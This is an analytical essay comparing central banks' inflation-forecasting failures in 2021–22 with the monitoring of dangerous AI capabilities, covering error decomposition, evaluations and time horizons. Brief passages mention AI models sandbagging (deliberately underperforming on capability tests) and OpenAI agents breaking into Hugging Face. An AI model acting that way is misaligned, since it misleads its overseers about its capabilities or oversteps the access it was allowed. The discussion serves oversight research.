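# Lessons for AI risk monitoring from central bank forecasting failures

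## How central banks forecast and how AI capabilities are monitored

Central banks set interest rates partly based on inflation forecasts. In 2021 and 2022, inflation in Britain, the United States and many other countries rose far higher and stayed high for longer than the banks' economists expected. Some of the banks later published studies of their forecasting errors. Around the same time, AI developers, research groups and governments began building a monitoring system to warn when an AI model acquires a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could enable severe harm, such as by helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. This system is too new to have much of a record to learn from, but central banks have a long, well-documented record, and parts of it are relevant to AI.

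### Why central banks forecast

The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the central bank of the United States) both aim for inflation of 2% a year. Their main tool is a short-term interest rate, which works slowly. After a rise in the rate, households and firms borrow less, then spend less, and later prices rise more slowly. Milton Friedman called these delays "long and variable lags". In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) says policymakers need a view of where the economy is heading because these lags delay the effects of today's decisions. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, wrote the review at the invitation of the Bank of England's governing body.

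A published forecast also helps explain the decision to the public. If people trust the bank to bring inflation back to 2%, they set wages and prices accordingly. Economists call long-run inflation expectations "anchored" when they stay near the target whatever current inflation does.

Most economic data are noisy, arrive late and get revised, so forecasters have to estimate even the current quarter (a step called nowcasting) before they can forecast future quarters.

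### What goes into a forecast

Most central banks start from a macroeconomic model, a set of equations linking spending, jobs, wages, prices and interest rates. At the time of Bernanke's review, the Bank of England's benchmark model was COMPASS, which has 18 observable variables and models the economy as the result of choices by individual households and firms. COMPASS fixes long-run inflation expectations at 2%, so simulated inflation tends to return to target regardless of what moved it away. The model has no detailed energy or financial sector. By 2023, staff relied more on smaller models and used COMPASS mainly to combine the results.

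The models rely on conditioning assumptions, which are paths for variables that the forecast takes as given. The Bank of England assumes that interest rates follow the path financial markets expect, oil and gas prices follow futures prices, and taxes and public spending follow the government's latest announcements. It sets the exchange rate path halfway between the current level and the path implied by international interest rate differences. As a result, the published forecast may differ from what the Bank's policymakers think will happen. For example, if markets expect rate cuts that the policymakers don't intend to make, the inflation forecast still assumes those cuts.

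This complicates any post-mortem. The forecast error (the outcome minus the forecast) mixes bad assumptions with bad modelling. Bernanke's suggestion is to rerun the old forecast with the values that the conditioning variables really took. Write *y* for the outcome, *f* for the forecasting method, *x*ᵃ for the assumed path of energy prices and the rest, and *x* for the actual path. Then

$$y - f(x^{a}) = [\,y - f(x)\,] + [\,f(x) - f(x^{a})\,]$$

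The last bracket is the error caused by wrong assumptions. The other bracket is the error that would have remained even if the forecasters had known energy prices perfectly, and it comes from the model, their judgement or some shock outside the list. In a hypothetical case where the forecast was 2%, the rerun gives 5% and actual inflation was 9%, the assumptions account for three points of the seven-point error and everything else accounts for four.

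No central bank relies on models alone. Forecasts also depend on judgement, sometimes more than on anything else. Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, for example, came to believe that high inflation was feeding into wages more strongly and for longer than the models implied, so they changed the wage and inflation forecasts. Forecasters normally add each round's adjustments to those from earlier rounds.

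### Two ways of organising the work

The Bank of England's policy committee and staff build one forecast together. The committee has nine members, five from inside the Bank and four outsiders appointed by the finance minister. Work begins five or six weeks before the policy meeting, when new national accounts come out. The staff start from the previous forecast, settle their estimates for the current and following quarter, and then adjust the medium-term numbers for news. Committee members join in the second or third week, question the draft and add their own judgements. About a week before the decision, the committee signs off on a three-year forecast, which the Bank publishes as the committee's best collective judgement. A member who disagrees can say so in a speech or before Parliament, but has no formal way to dissent from the forecast.

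The Fed keeps its staff forecast separate from its policymakers' projections. Before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, Federal Reserve Board staff write a confidential forecast in a document called the Tealbook. The Fed usually releases it to the public about five years later. In 2021 and 2022, the policymakers also submitted their own projections four times a year, each assuming the interest-rate path that policymaker thought appropriate, and the Fed published a summary immediately.

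Staff analysis and committee negotiation are hard to tell apart in the Bank of England's published number. The Fed's Tealbook records what its staff believed and when, which makes their mistakes easier to learn from. Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025) work through that record meeting by meeting in *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019*. All three are Board staff, but they published this inside account well before the Tealbooks of 2021 and 2022 were due for release.

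### The Fed staff's Phillips curve

A Phillips curve is an equation relating inflation to slack in the economy, expected inflation and supply shocks. Peneva and colleagues summarise the staff's view on the eve of the pandemic in this one:

$$\pi_t = \alpha\,\pi_{t-1} + \beta\,(U_t - U_t^{*}) + Z_t + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{t-1}^{*} + \epsilon_t, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Here πₜ is core inflation in the current period, which leaves out food and energy prices.

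- απₜ₋₁ carries over part of the last period's inflation, because prices do not adjust to a shock at once.
- β(Uₜ − Uₜ*) is the effect of slack. Uₜ is the unemployment rate and Uₜ* the rate at which the labour market pushes inflation neither up nor down. β is negative, so high unemployment lowers inflation.
- Zₜ stands for supply shocks, meaning changes in import and energy prices relative to other prices.
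- (1−α)π*ₜ₋₁ pulls inflation towards its long-run trend π*, which the staff call underlying inflation and which they believed long-run expectations ultimately determine.
- εₜ is everything temporary and particular, such as a jump in medical prices after the government changes what it pays hospitals.

The smaller α is, the faster a shock fades. If α were 0.5 (again an invented number), a one-off shock of one percentage point would add half a point to inflation in the next period, a quarter in the one after, and soon almost nothing. Since α and 1−α sum to one, a lasting one-point rise in the trend eventually raises inflation by a full point. If the unemployment gap stays at some value *g*, inflation settles at π* + β*g*/(1−α), which is close to the trend when β is small.

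The staff thought that β was small, that π* did not respond to current conditions, including past inflation, and that supply shocks other than import prices barely affected core inflation. These beliefs were reasonable given the evidence. From the mid-1990s, core inflation had stayed in a narrow range through large swings in oil prices and unemployment, and even the disruption after Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami had only a small, short-lived effect on US prices. But with all three beliefs combined, the equation yields a forecast of mild inflation under almost any circumstances.

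The staff did not fully understand why the trend had become so steady or the curve so flat, so when the pandemic hit they had no good way to judge whether either would last. They were aware of this problem, and in March 2021 they added allowances for supply bottlenecks and for a steeper curve at very low unemployment. They kept both modest because they lacked historical cases to go on. Inflation then ran well above their forecasts until late 2022.

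### How AI monitoring works in late 2026

Different organisations produce a handful of partial measures of AI capability, on different schedules and for different purposes, and no statistical office publishes a monthly figure.

Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do before or after release, are the form of monitoring closest to the danger. Developers run most of them, with help from outside specialists and from government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes three approaches. The least demanding compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. A more demanding approach tests for a specific skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as coaching a novice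 through laboratory work that a biological weapon would require. The most demanding simulates a long stretch of an attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it, and measures how much more often the model's users succeed.

These tests help show whether a model has reached a danger threshold, which is the capability level at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that contain such thresholds. A typical one is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developers write these frameworks themselves and can change them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included commitments to pause or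 halt, and that its February 2026 rewrite replaced these with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Most legal thresholds use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then evaluate it, test it adversarially and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. Compute is easy to count, and research groups such as Epoch AI estimate it from outside, but it doesn't directly measure what a model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a threshold at that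 level would miss them.

The best-known measure of the general trend is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, produces the measure and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. Each AI model attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and finds the task length at which predicted success is 50%.

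A two-hour time horizon refers to the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they would take a new hire or freelancer who lacks context. The model usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work.

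METR's measurements also have an upper limit. In May 2026 it added a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Central banks have plenty of trouble with their data, but a consumer price index can still measure inflation when it is high.

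A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The best-known example, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, puts models on one scale so researchers can compare them over time, even when older benchmarks have become too easy to separate newer models. Developers can also track pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text before any further training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Monitoring only loss would therefore miss whatever a model gained at that stage.

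Anthropic has also begun publishing figures on its own operations. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Outsiders can check such figures only as far as the company allows. METR's evaluators had unusually deep access for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The Fed also keeps its Tealbook secret, but customarily releases it after a set period.

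Incident reports describe events that have already happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor that separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. Its scope is broad enough to include the OECD's *US Federal Reserve Monitors AI Investment Risks* (2026), an entry on Fed officials' unease about borrowing and investment in the AI industry, which has little to do with what any model can do. Investigating a single incident can reveal more than counting entries, as when METR examined the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

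### Forecasting, detecting and warning

Talk of "early warning" tends to run together three separate tasks, and success at one is no guarantee of success at the others.

Forecasting a level means predicting the value of a quantity at a future date, such as inflation in two years or the time horizon of the best model next December. These forecasts are almost always off by some amount, and the size of the error is usually measured by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error. Most of what the central banks published about 2021 and 2022 concerns forecasting levels.

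Detection means judging whether a level has already been reached, and it can fail through a miss, a false alarm or a delay. Detecting a given level of inflation is fairly easy because the official index comes out every month. Detection is the main difficulty in monitoring dangerous capabilities, because a test shows what a model did under certain conditions, and the model might have done more with a better prompt or better tools. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Failing a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than passing is that it has one.

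Rare events, such as a banking collapse or a catastrophic misuse of AI, are even harder to warn of because there are so few cases to learn from. Their rarity also means that even a fairly accurate indicator can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a disaster strikes in one quarter out of a hundred, and an indicator gives a warning before 90% of disasters but also in 10% of quiet quarters. Over a thousand quarters, it would catch nine of the ten disasters and raise 99 false alarms, so only one alarm in twelve would be real. Such an indicator may still be worth having if responding to an alarm takes little money or effort.

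The inflation surge was partly a problem of forecasting a level and partly one of rare events. Fed staff misjudged how high inflation would go, in good part because of a pandemic, a war and the breakdown of supply chains. Bernanke concludes that unusually large errors were probably inevitable in those circumstances. A lesson about forecasting inflation better may therefore be of little help in detecting a weapons-relevant skill in an AI system, and applying it there requires a separate argument.

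### Published comparisons between the two fields

Few authors have compared economic monitoring with AI monitoring, and those who have mostly draw on bank regulation. No published work appears to compare the inflation forecasts of 2021 and 2022 with AI capability monitoring. Any lessons for AI from that episode are therefore inferences that published research has not tested.

Mehta comes closest. The paper starts from the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which added tools for risks building up across the whole banking system to the older tools for single banks. Mehta argues that AI governance still has only tools for single firms, in the form of evaluations and company policies, and adapts six banking mechanisms to AI. One of them relies on an indicator. When bank regulators decide whether banks must hold extra capital, they watch the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending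 has risen above its usual level relative to the economy. Mehta's counterpart, a Capability Surge Index, would track how fast a combined measure of training compute, autonomy and reach is growing across the leading developers, supplemented by benchmark trends and any crossings of danger thresholds. A high reading would require a public authority to make a decision and give its reasons, but would not tighten the rules automatically.

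Mehta acknowledges that the analogy fails in several ways. Capability has no balance sheet for an auditor to check, and no market continuously reprices a developer's risk. AI changes over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years. AI also has no equivalent of the central bank that lends freely in a panic. Mehta considers the objection that ratios and tiers might look rigorous without the conditions that make them work, and replies that the metrics should be tested in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them. That is a fair reply, but the paper contains no such test. A more basic difficulty is that economists could check the credit-to-GDP gap against decades of banking crises in many countries, whereas the Capability Surge Index has no comparable history to fit.

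Bank supervisors can read internal documents, question staff and demand changes. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that officials with similar powers over AI developers could learn of capability gains before the public does. He also warns that supervisors may grow too deferential to the firms, use their discretion arbitrarily, or become a target for hackers.

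In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited embedded bank supervisors as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The following month Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. SE Gyges rejects the parallel in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) because METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Gyges is right on this point, because supervision in Wills's account combines access to information with the power to act on it, and the embedded evaluators have only the access.

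*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also applies banks' methods for managing unreliable models, including stress testing, to AI agents. It emphasizes reverse stress testing, in which the analyst starts from a failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it. It argues that nobody can list the dangerous scenarios for AI agents in advance, so analysts should start from the failure instead.

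Much of the other writing that connects the two fields is about how AI might affect finance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, has studied how authorities can track financial firms' adoption of AI. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, has warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that the capabilities of frontier models are advancing faster than the safeguards around them, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

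## How large the 2021–2022 forecast errors were and where they came from

The root mean squared error (RMSE) of the Bank of England's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts rose from 0.64 percentage points in the five years before the pandemic to 4.60 between spring 2021 and autumn 2023. Bernanke compared this record with those of six other central banks and found little reason to single out the Bank for criticism, because the others had largely missed the surge in inflation too.

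### The comparison with other central banks

The other six were the Fed, the European Central Bank, and the central banks of Canada, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden. Bernanke's team gathered the forecasts each bank had made since 2015 and checked them against the inflation measure that the bank itself targets. These are the RMSEs for inflation one year ahead, in percentage points:

| Central bank | 2015–19 | 2020 Q1–2021 Q1 | 2021 Q2–2023 Q3 |
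|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden (Riksbank) | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway (Norges Bank) | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |

Each figure in the last column is based on only ten quarters, and neighbouring quarters share most of the same shocks, so the gap between 4.60 and 4.99 means very little. The increase from the first column to the last, which is more than threefold in every row and thirteenfold in Sweden's, is much more informative.

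Bernanke warns against reading the table as a ranking of skill. Expensive natural gas hit Britain and the euro area harder than the United States, for example, and the banks target different price indices.

The Fed is missing from the table because its calendar yields only one usable observation a year. The Bank of England forecasts a fixed number of quarters ahead, so it produces a new one-year-ahead forecast every quarter. Fed policymakers forecast inflation for whole years, from one fourth quarter to the next, so all the projections they publish within a calendar year cover the same periods. Only the December projections are one-year-ahead forecasts. The Bank of Canada has a similar calendar, but it gave Bernanke's team figures that follow the Bank of England's timing.

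According to the San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024), policymakers' first inflation forecast for any year, made about three years ahead, was always close to 2%. Inflation averaged 4.6% in 2021–2023, so those first forecasts were too low by roughly two and a half points on average. Fed staff made a similar error at shorter range. In March 2021 they expected core inflation of 2.2% for that year, but Peneva and colleagues report that it was 4.6%.

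### Why more forecasters would not have helped

Outside forecasters made errors similar to the Bank of England's, so a second opinion from them would probably not have helped much. Bernanke compared the Bank's forecasts with the average forecast of a large panel compiled by the firm Consensus Economics. In the worst period, the panel's RMSE was 4.67 and the Bank's was 4.60. Over 2015–2023 as a whole, their one-year-ahead errors had a correlation of 0.97.

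Averaging forecasts works by cancelling errors, so it needs errors that differ. Suppose *n* forecasters have errors that average zero and have the same variance σ², and every pair of them has correlation ρ. The error of their average forecast then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

If forecasters' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging ten forecasts lowers the RMSE by about two-thirds compared with a single forecast. If ρ is 0.97, averaging ten lowers it by 1.4%, and averaging an unlimited number lowers it by 1.5%, or 0.07 points on an RMSE of 4.60. Individual forecasters probably differ from one another more than the Bank differed from the panel's average, but that average still missed by as much as the Bank did.

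Disagreement between forecasters can be useful because their errors can cancel out. At one point in 2021, the Bank's one-year-ahead growth forecast was about ten percentage points too high and the panel's was about ten points too low, so the average of the two would have been nearly right. The forecasts differed because the Bank and the panel had held different views on how Britain would emerge from the pandemic.

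A high correlation doesn't show why everyone missed. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) suggests that the Bank and outside forecasters may have agreed partly because both took their interest-rate path from financial markets. Forecasters with entirely different models would also have missed together if the cause was a war that none of them foresaw. Either way, agreement among forecasters who share a model or its inputs is weak evidence that they are right, and hiring more of them adds little.

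The same caution should apply to AI, although this is an inference from the inflation record. In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) forecast AI progress, among other topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress on all four AI benchmarks with known results. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters a 2.3% chance, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across all 38 settled questions, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the trend.

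### Accuracy, bias and efficiency

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compared the Bank's forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with simple alternatives that used only the data available at the time. One was an autoregression, which predicts inflation only from its own recent values. One year ahead, its root mean squared error was 20% higher than the Bank's. Two and three years ahead, the two were equally accurate, so the Bank's models and expert judgement did not improve on the autoregression at the horizon where interest rates have most of their effect.

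When run without human judgement, COMPASS, the Bank's main model, was slightly more accurate than the published forecasts two and three years ahead. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Bank staff used a version they had improved after the inflation surge.

How well the Bank did also depends on how heavily one penalises large errors. Coroneo compared the Bank's forecasts with a forecast that inflation would stay at its current rate. For 2019–2023, the Bank's were clearly more accurate at every horizon if an eight-point error counts as eight times as bad as a one-point error. The Bank's advantage is much less certain with squared errors, which make the eight-point error count as 64 times as bad.

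The Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts had almost no bias, or average error, in 2015–19, but in 2022–25 inflation was on average 3.9 points above them. The autoregression had the same 3.9-point bias, though it uses no economic theory and so can't have shared the Bank's theoretical mistakes. The bias may therefore partly reflect a run of shocks that all pushed prices up, and it doesn't by itself show that the economists' beliefs were wrong.

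Forecasts are efficient if forecasters made good use of the information they had. The weaker tests of efficiency check, for instance, whether earlier revisions predict later ones, or whether scaling every forecast up or down would have made the forecasts more accurate. The Bank's inflation forecasts mostly passed these tests, but its forecasts of growth, wages and unemployment failed several.

Stronger tests examine several variables together. If inflation is repeatedly higher than forecast when forecasters correctly predict rising wages, they have probably underestimated the link between the two. Kanngiesser and Willems (2024), cited by the Bank of England, found this pattern in the Bank's forecasts from 2011 to 2024. They also found that the Bank had underestimated how much low unemployment raises inflation and how strongly and quickly higher interest rates reduce it. The results depend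 on the years chosen, and a third factor could be moving both variables, so the Bank treats the results as a guide to further research.

### Splitting an error into its parts

Rerunning an old forecast with the true inputs isolates the error caused by wrong inputs. The remaining error combines the effects of shocks that the model could not represent with mistakes in its equations, and separating the two requires a second model.

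As before, let *f* be the old model, *x*ᵃ the assumed inputs, *x* the actual ones and *y* the outcome. Let *g* be a better model, which also has a term *s* for a new shock such as factory closures. Then

$$y - f(x^{a}) = \underbrace{[f(x)-f(x^{a})]}_{\text{wrong inputs}} + \underbrace{[g(x,0)-f(x)]}_{\text{wrong model}} + \underbrace{[g(x,s)-g(x,0)]}_{\text{new shock}} + \underbrace{[y-g(x,s)]}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

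For the earlier invented case, with a forecast of 2% and actual inflation of 9%, the full procedure would go like this:

1. Run the old model with the actual inputs. The result rises from 2% to 5%, so wrong inputs account for three points.
2. Run the better model with the same inputs and the shock set to zero. If it gives 6%, mistakes in the old equations account for one point.
3. Add the shock. If the result is now 8.5%, the shock accounts for two and a half points.
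4. Compare this with the outcome. Half a point remains unexplained.

Step 1 is the most trustworthy because it uses a model that existed before anyone knew the outcome. Economists usually build the better model afterwards, partly by fitting it to the episode they want to explain. A different choice of model would change how much of the error they attribute to the shock and how much to the equations.

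The actual inputs also depend partly on the outcome. The Bank of England raised interest rates by 5.15 percentage points between December 2021 and September 2023 because inflation was high, whereas markets in August 2021 had implied a rise of 0.45 points. Rerunning the old forecast with the actual path of interest rates therefore builds in the Bank's response to inflation that the forecast missed.

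### The Fed staff's rerun

Peneva and colleagues carried out the first step for the United States. They estimated a Phillips curve much like the staff's pre-pandemic one on data from 1988 to 2019, then ran it forward from the start of 2020 using the actual paths of import prices, energy prices and the unemployment gap (its measure of slack).

Several of these inputs were wrong. Staff had expected much lower import and energy inflation. They had predicted the fall in unemployment well but overestimated how quickly people would return to the labour force, so the labour market was tighter than they thought. Even with these errors corrected, the equation accounted for only a small part of the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022.

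Peneva and colleagues call the rest specification error. They use the term broadly, to cover both shortages that the equation left out, such as the lack of computer chips for cars, and possible faults in the equation itself. Inflation may respond more sharply when unemployment is very low or when demand recovers quickly, and the unemployment gap may have understated how tight the labour market was. Replacing the gap with a measure based on job vacancies would have added less than half a percentage point to predicted inflation in either year.

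They don't divide the remainder because one episode isn't enough. Suppose inflation is three points above the equation's prediction at a time when unemployment is unusually low and blocked ports are causing shortages. A much steeper Phillips curve would fit that observation, but so would a curve with the same slope that the shortages had shifted up by three points. To tell them apart, economists would need a period of very low unemployment without shortages, or of shortages without low unemployment.

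Whether the Phillips curve shifted or steepened matters for the next forecast. The effect of a shift fades once port congestion clears, but a steeper curve would raise inflation again the next time unemployment fell that low. Fed staff think the shift was the main cause and that some steepening probably also occurred.

### The Bank of England's counterfactuals

In August 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then fall back towards 2%. Inflation averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter.

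Bank staff reran the August 2021 forecast with the energy prices that followed. The gas price assumed for the third quarter of 2022 was 77% below the actual price. Correcting for energy prices, including their effect on other firms' costs, removed about four percentage points of the error, or roughly half.

Most of the rest came from the prices that Britain's trading partners charged for their exports, which rose faster than staff had forecast. Under the Bank's usual assumptions, this would have added nearly one point to British inflation. Staff estimate that it added about two points more than that, because firms passed on higher costs faster and more fully than usual. That leaves roughly one point of the error. The sum is approximate because the estimates come from different methods and the unexpected rise in interest rates pushed inflation down.

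This account explains the peak but not what came after. Since mid-2021, inflation has averaged nearly two percentage points above the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts, and wage growth nearly three. The conditioning assumptions explain little of these errors. For forecasts made between November 2021 and August 2022, energy prices later fell by more than assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. The error left unexplained after accounting for the assumptions is therefore larger than the original error.

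The Bank's main explanation is that high inflation raised people's expectations and then their wages, which kept prices rising. In one model, this effect was nearly one percentage point in late 2023. The Bank also thinks firms and workers may have made a more lasting change to how they set prices and wages, but it isn't yet confident of this. It has only five three-year-ahead forecasts from this period to check.

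Some wrong inputs to a forecast are foreseeable. In its February 2021 forecast, the Bank assumed that the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers, would end on schedule. Bernanke notes that an extension was widely expected, but the Bank's convention was to use only announced policy. The government extended the scheme shortly afterwards, and unemployment came in well below the forecast. An error decomposition does not distinguish this kind of error from a surprise.

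### Why the two banks reached different answers

The Bank of England and the Fed staff appear to explain their forecast errors differently, with the Bank attributing them to its inputs and the Fed staff to their equation. Part of the difference comes from the different shocks to the two economies, but much of it comes from how each institution set up its exercise.

The Bank was explaining headline inflation, which includes household energy bills, while the Fed staff were explaining core inflation, which excludes them. Energy prices could therefore affect the Fed staff's result only by raising the costs of other goods and services. Their equation gave this effect little weight because it was estimated on data from decades in which energy had barely moved core inflation. If firms passed on more of their energy costs in 2022 than before, the Fed's method counts the extra inflation as specification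 error.

The Bank's method does not, because staff calculated the four points with a later version of COMPASS, in which they had improved the treatment of energy. In the notation above, the Fed staff measured *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ᵃ), while the Bank's energy estimate is closer to *g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*ᵃ). Some of the error that the Bank attributes to energy prices could therefore have come from a fault in its 2021 model.

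The two percentage points of extra pass-through from export prices are a clearer case. The Bank lists them under global factors, and higher world prices did trigger them, but the 2021 models would have missed them even with perfect knowledge of those prices. Fed staff would therefore have called them specification error. By that standard, the model caused at least a quarter of the Bank's peak error and most of the later persistence, so the Bank's and Fed staff's accounts differ less than their headline findings suggest.

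### The same split for an AI forecast

No published source appears to split an AI forecast error in this way, so what follows adapts the central banks' method. The inputs are things like training compute, spending and research staff. The model is a belief about how much capability those inputs will buy. AI forecasts also need a term that inflation forecasts can mostly do without, because the recorded score may not match what the AI system can do. Let *c* be the score the system would earn in a sound test with good tools and prompts, and *y* the score on record. Then

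$$y - f(x^{a}) = \underbrace{[f(x)-f(x^{a})]}_{\text{wrong inputs}} + \underbrace{[c-f(x)]}_{\text{wrong relation}} + \underbrace{[y-c]}_{\text{wrong measurement}}$$

The middle bracket includes the effect of a new training method that gets better results from the same compute, as well as mistakes about the relation. The last bracket includes the effects of weak prompts, leaked test questions and deliberate underperformance.

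British statisticians revise economic growth figures after publishing them, but not consumer price inflation, so the measurement term causes central banks little trouble with inflation. Since August 2021, the Bank of England's estimates of growth over the latest year have had an RMSE of 0.5 percentage points against the first official figures and 1.4 against later, revised ones, so much of their apparent accuracy was agreement with figures that turned out to be wrong.

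A forecast of AI benchmark scores can also fail because it misjudges which results developers will publish, even if it is right about the underlying skill. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a survey was fairly close on most benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Some respondents had apparently expected developers to be reluctant to report high scores.

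Input and capability errors can have opposite signs, as they did for some of the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts. An earlier review from Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, although its author doubted that every compute measure was relevant to AI. Taken at face value, these findings imply that correcting the compute forecasts would have made the benchmark forecasts less accurate. The benchmark errors alone would therefore understate the error in the assumed relation between compute and benchmark performance.

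### A worked case: AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Eli (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, checked its claims about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The 65% figure mixes inputs with results. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. The figure is an average by category, which limits the weight of those seven; averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. Comparing one capability forecast with its inputs is a better way to find the source of an error.

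The scenario predicted that the best AI agents' score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Eli gives the best actual score as 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That was 10.5 points below the forecast, and the score had risen by about a fifth of the predicted amount.

OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted in the AI-2027 scenario, though its valuation rose more slowly than predicted. Compute across the industry was also close to the prediction, with the possible exception of the largest single training run. *Checking in on AI-2027* quotes the scenario's assumption that the leading developer would have a public model trained with 10²⁷ operations. Eli's best guess is that no company had by then used far more training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but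 this is very uncertain because developers disclose so little. Kaplan later said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that the assumption was too high, at least for Anthropic.

If the inputs were roughly right, most of the shortfall must come from the assumed relation between inputs and score or from the measurement, much as the Fed staff found for inflation. Nobody can confirm this by rerunning the forecast with the true inputs, because the scenario gives a SWE-bench score but no equation for deriving it from compute. The group's later forecasting model comes closer to providing one. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), its original version used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to automate coding. If a forecast included a written link like that, outsiders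 could insert the true compute figures if they ever became available.

**Measurement.** *Checking in on AI-2027* reports a score of 80% for Claude Opus 4.1 on the same benchmark, which would cut the error from 10.5 points to 5. Gaps like this often come from differences in the test set-up, such as whether the system gets one attempt or several. The scenario specifies a benchmark and a score but no set-up, so both gradings are defensible.

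Two other forecasts in the scenario had measurement or clerical problems. Eli reports that time horizons at an 80% success rate grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the group's published graph, which was drawn incorrectly. Anyone who graded the forecast against that graph would have attributed the gap to the theory instead of the drawing error.

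The scenario also predicted how much AI would speed up AI research. Progress on this measure looked slow mainly because the AI Futures Project had since lowered its estimate of the starting point. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The AI Futures Project (2026) argued that there had been real progress from a lower starting point and that the grade was arguably too harsh. There is little evidence on what the starting point was. In a controlled trial by METR using early-2025 tools, programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI, while technical staff at Anthropic, in a later survey, estimated their own coding speed-up at a median of two times.

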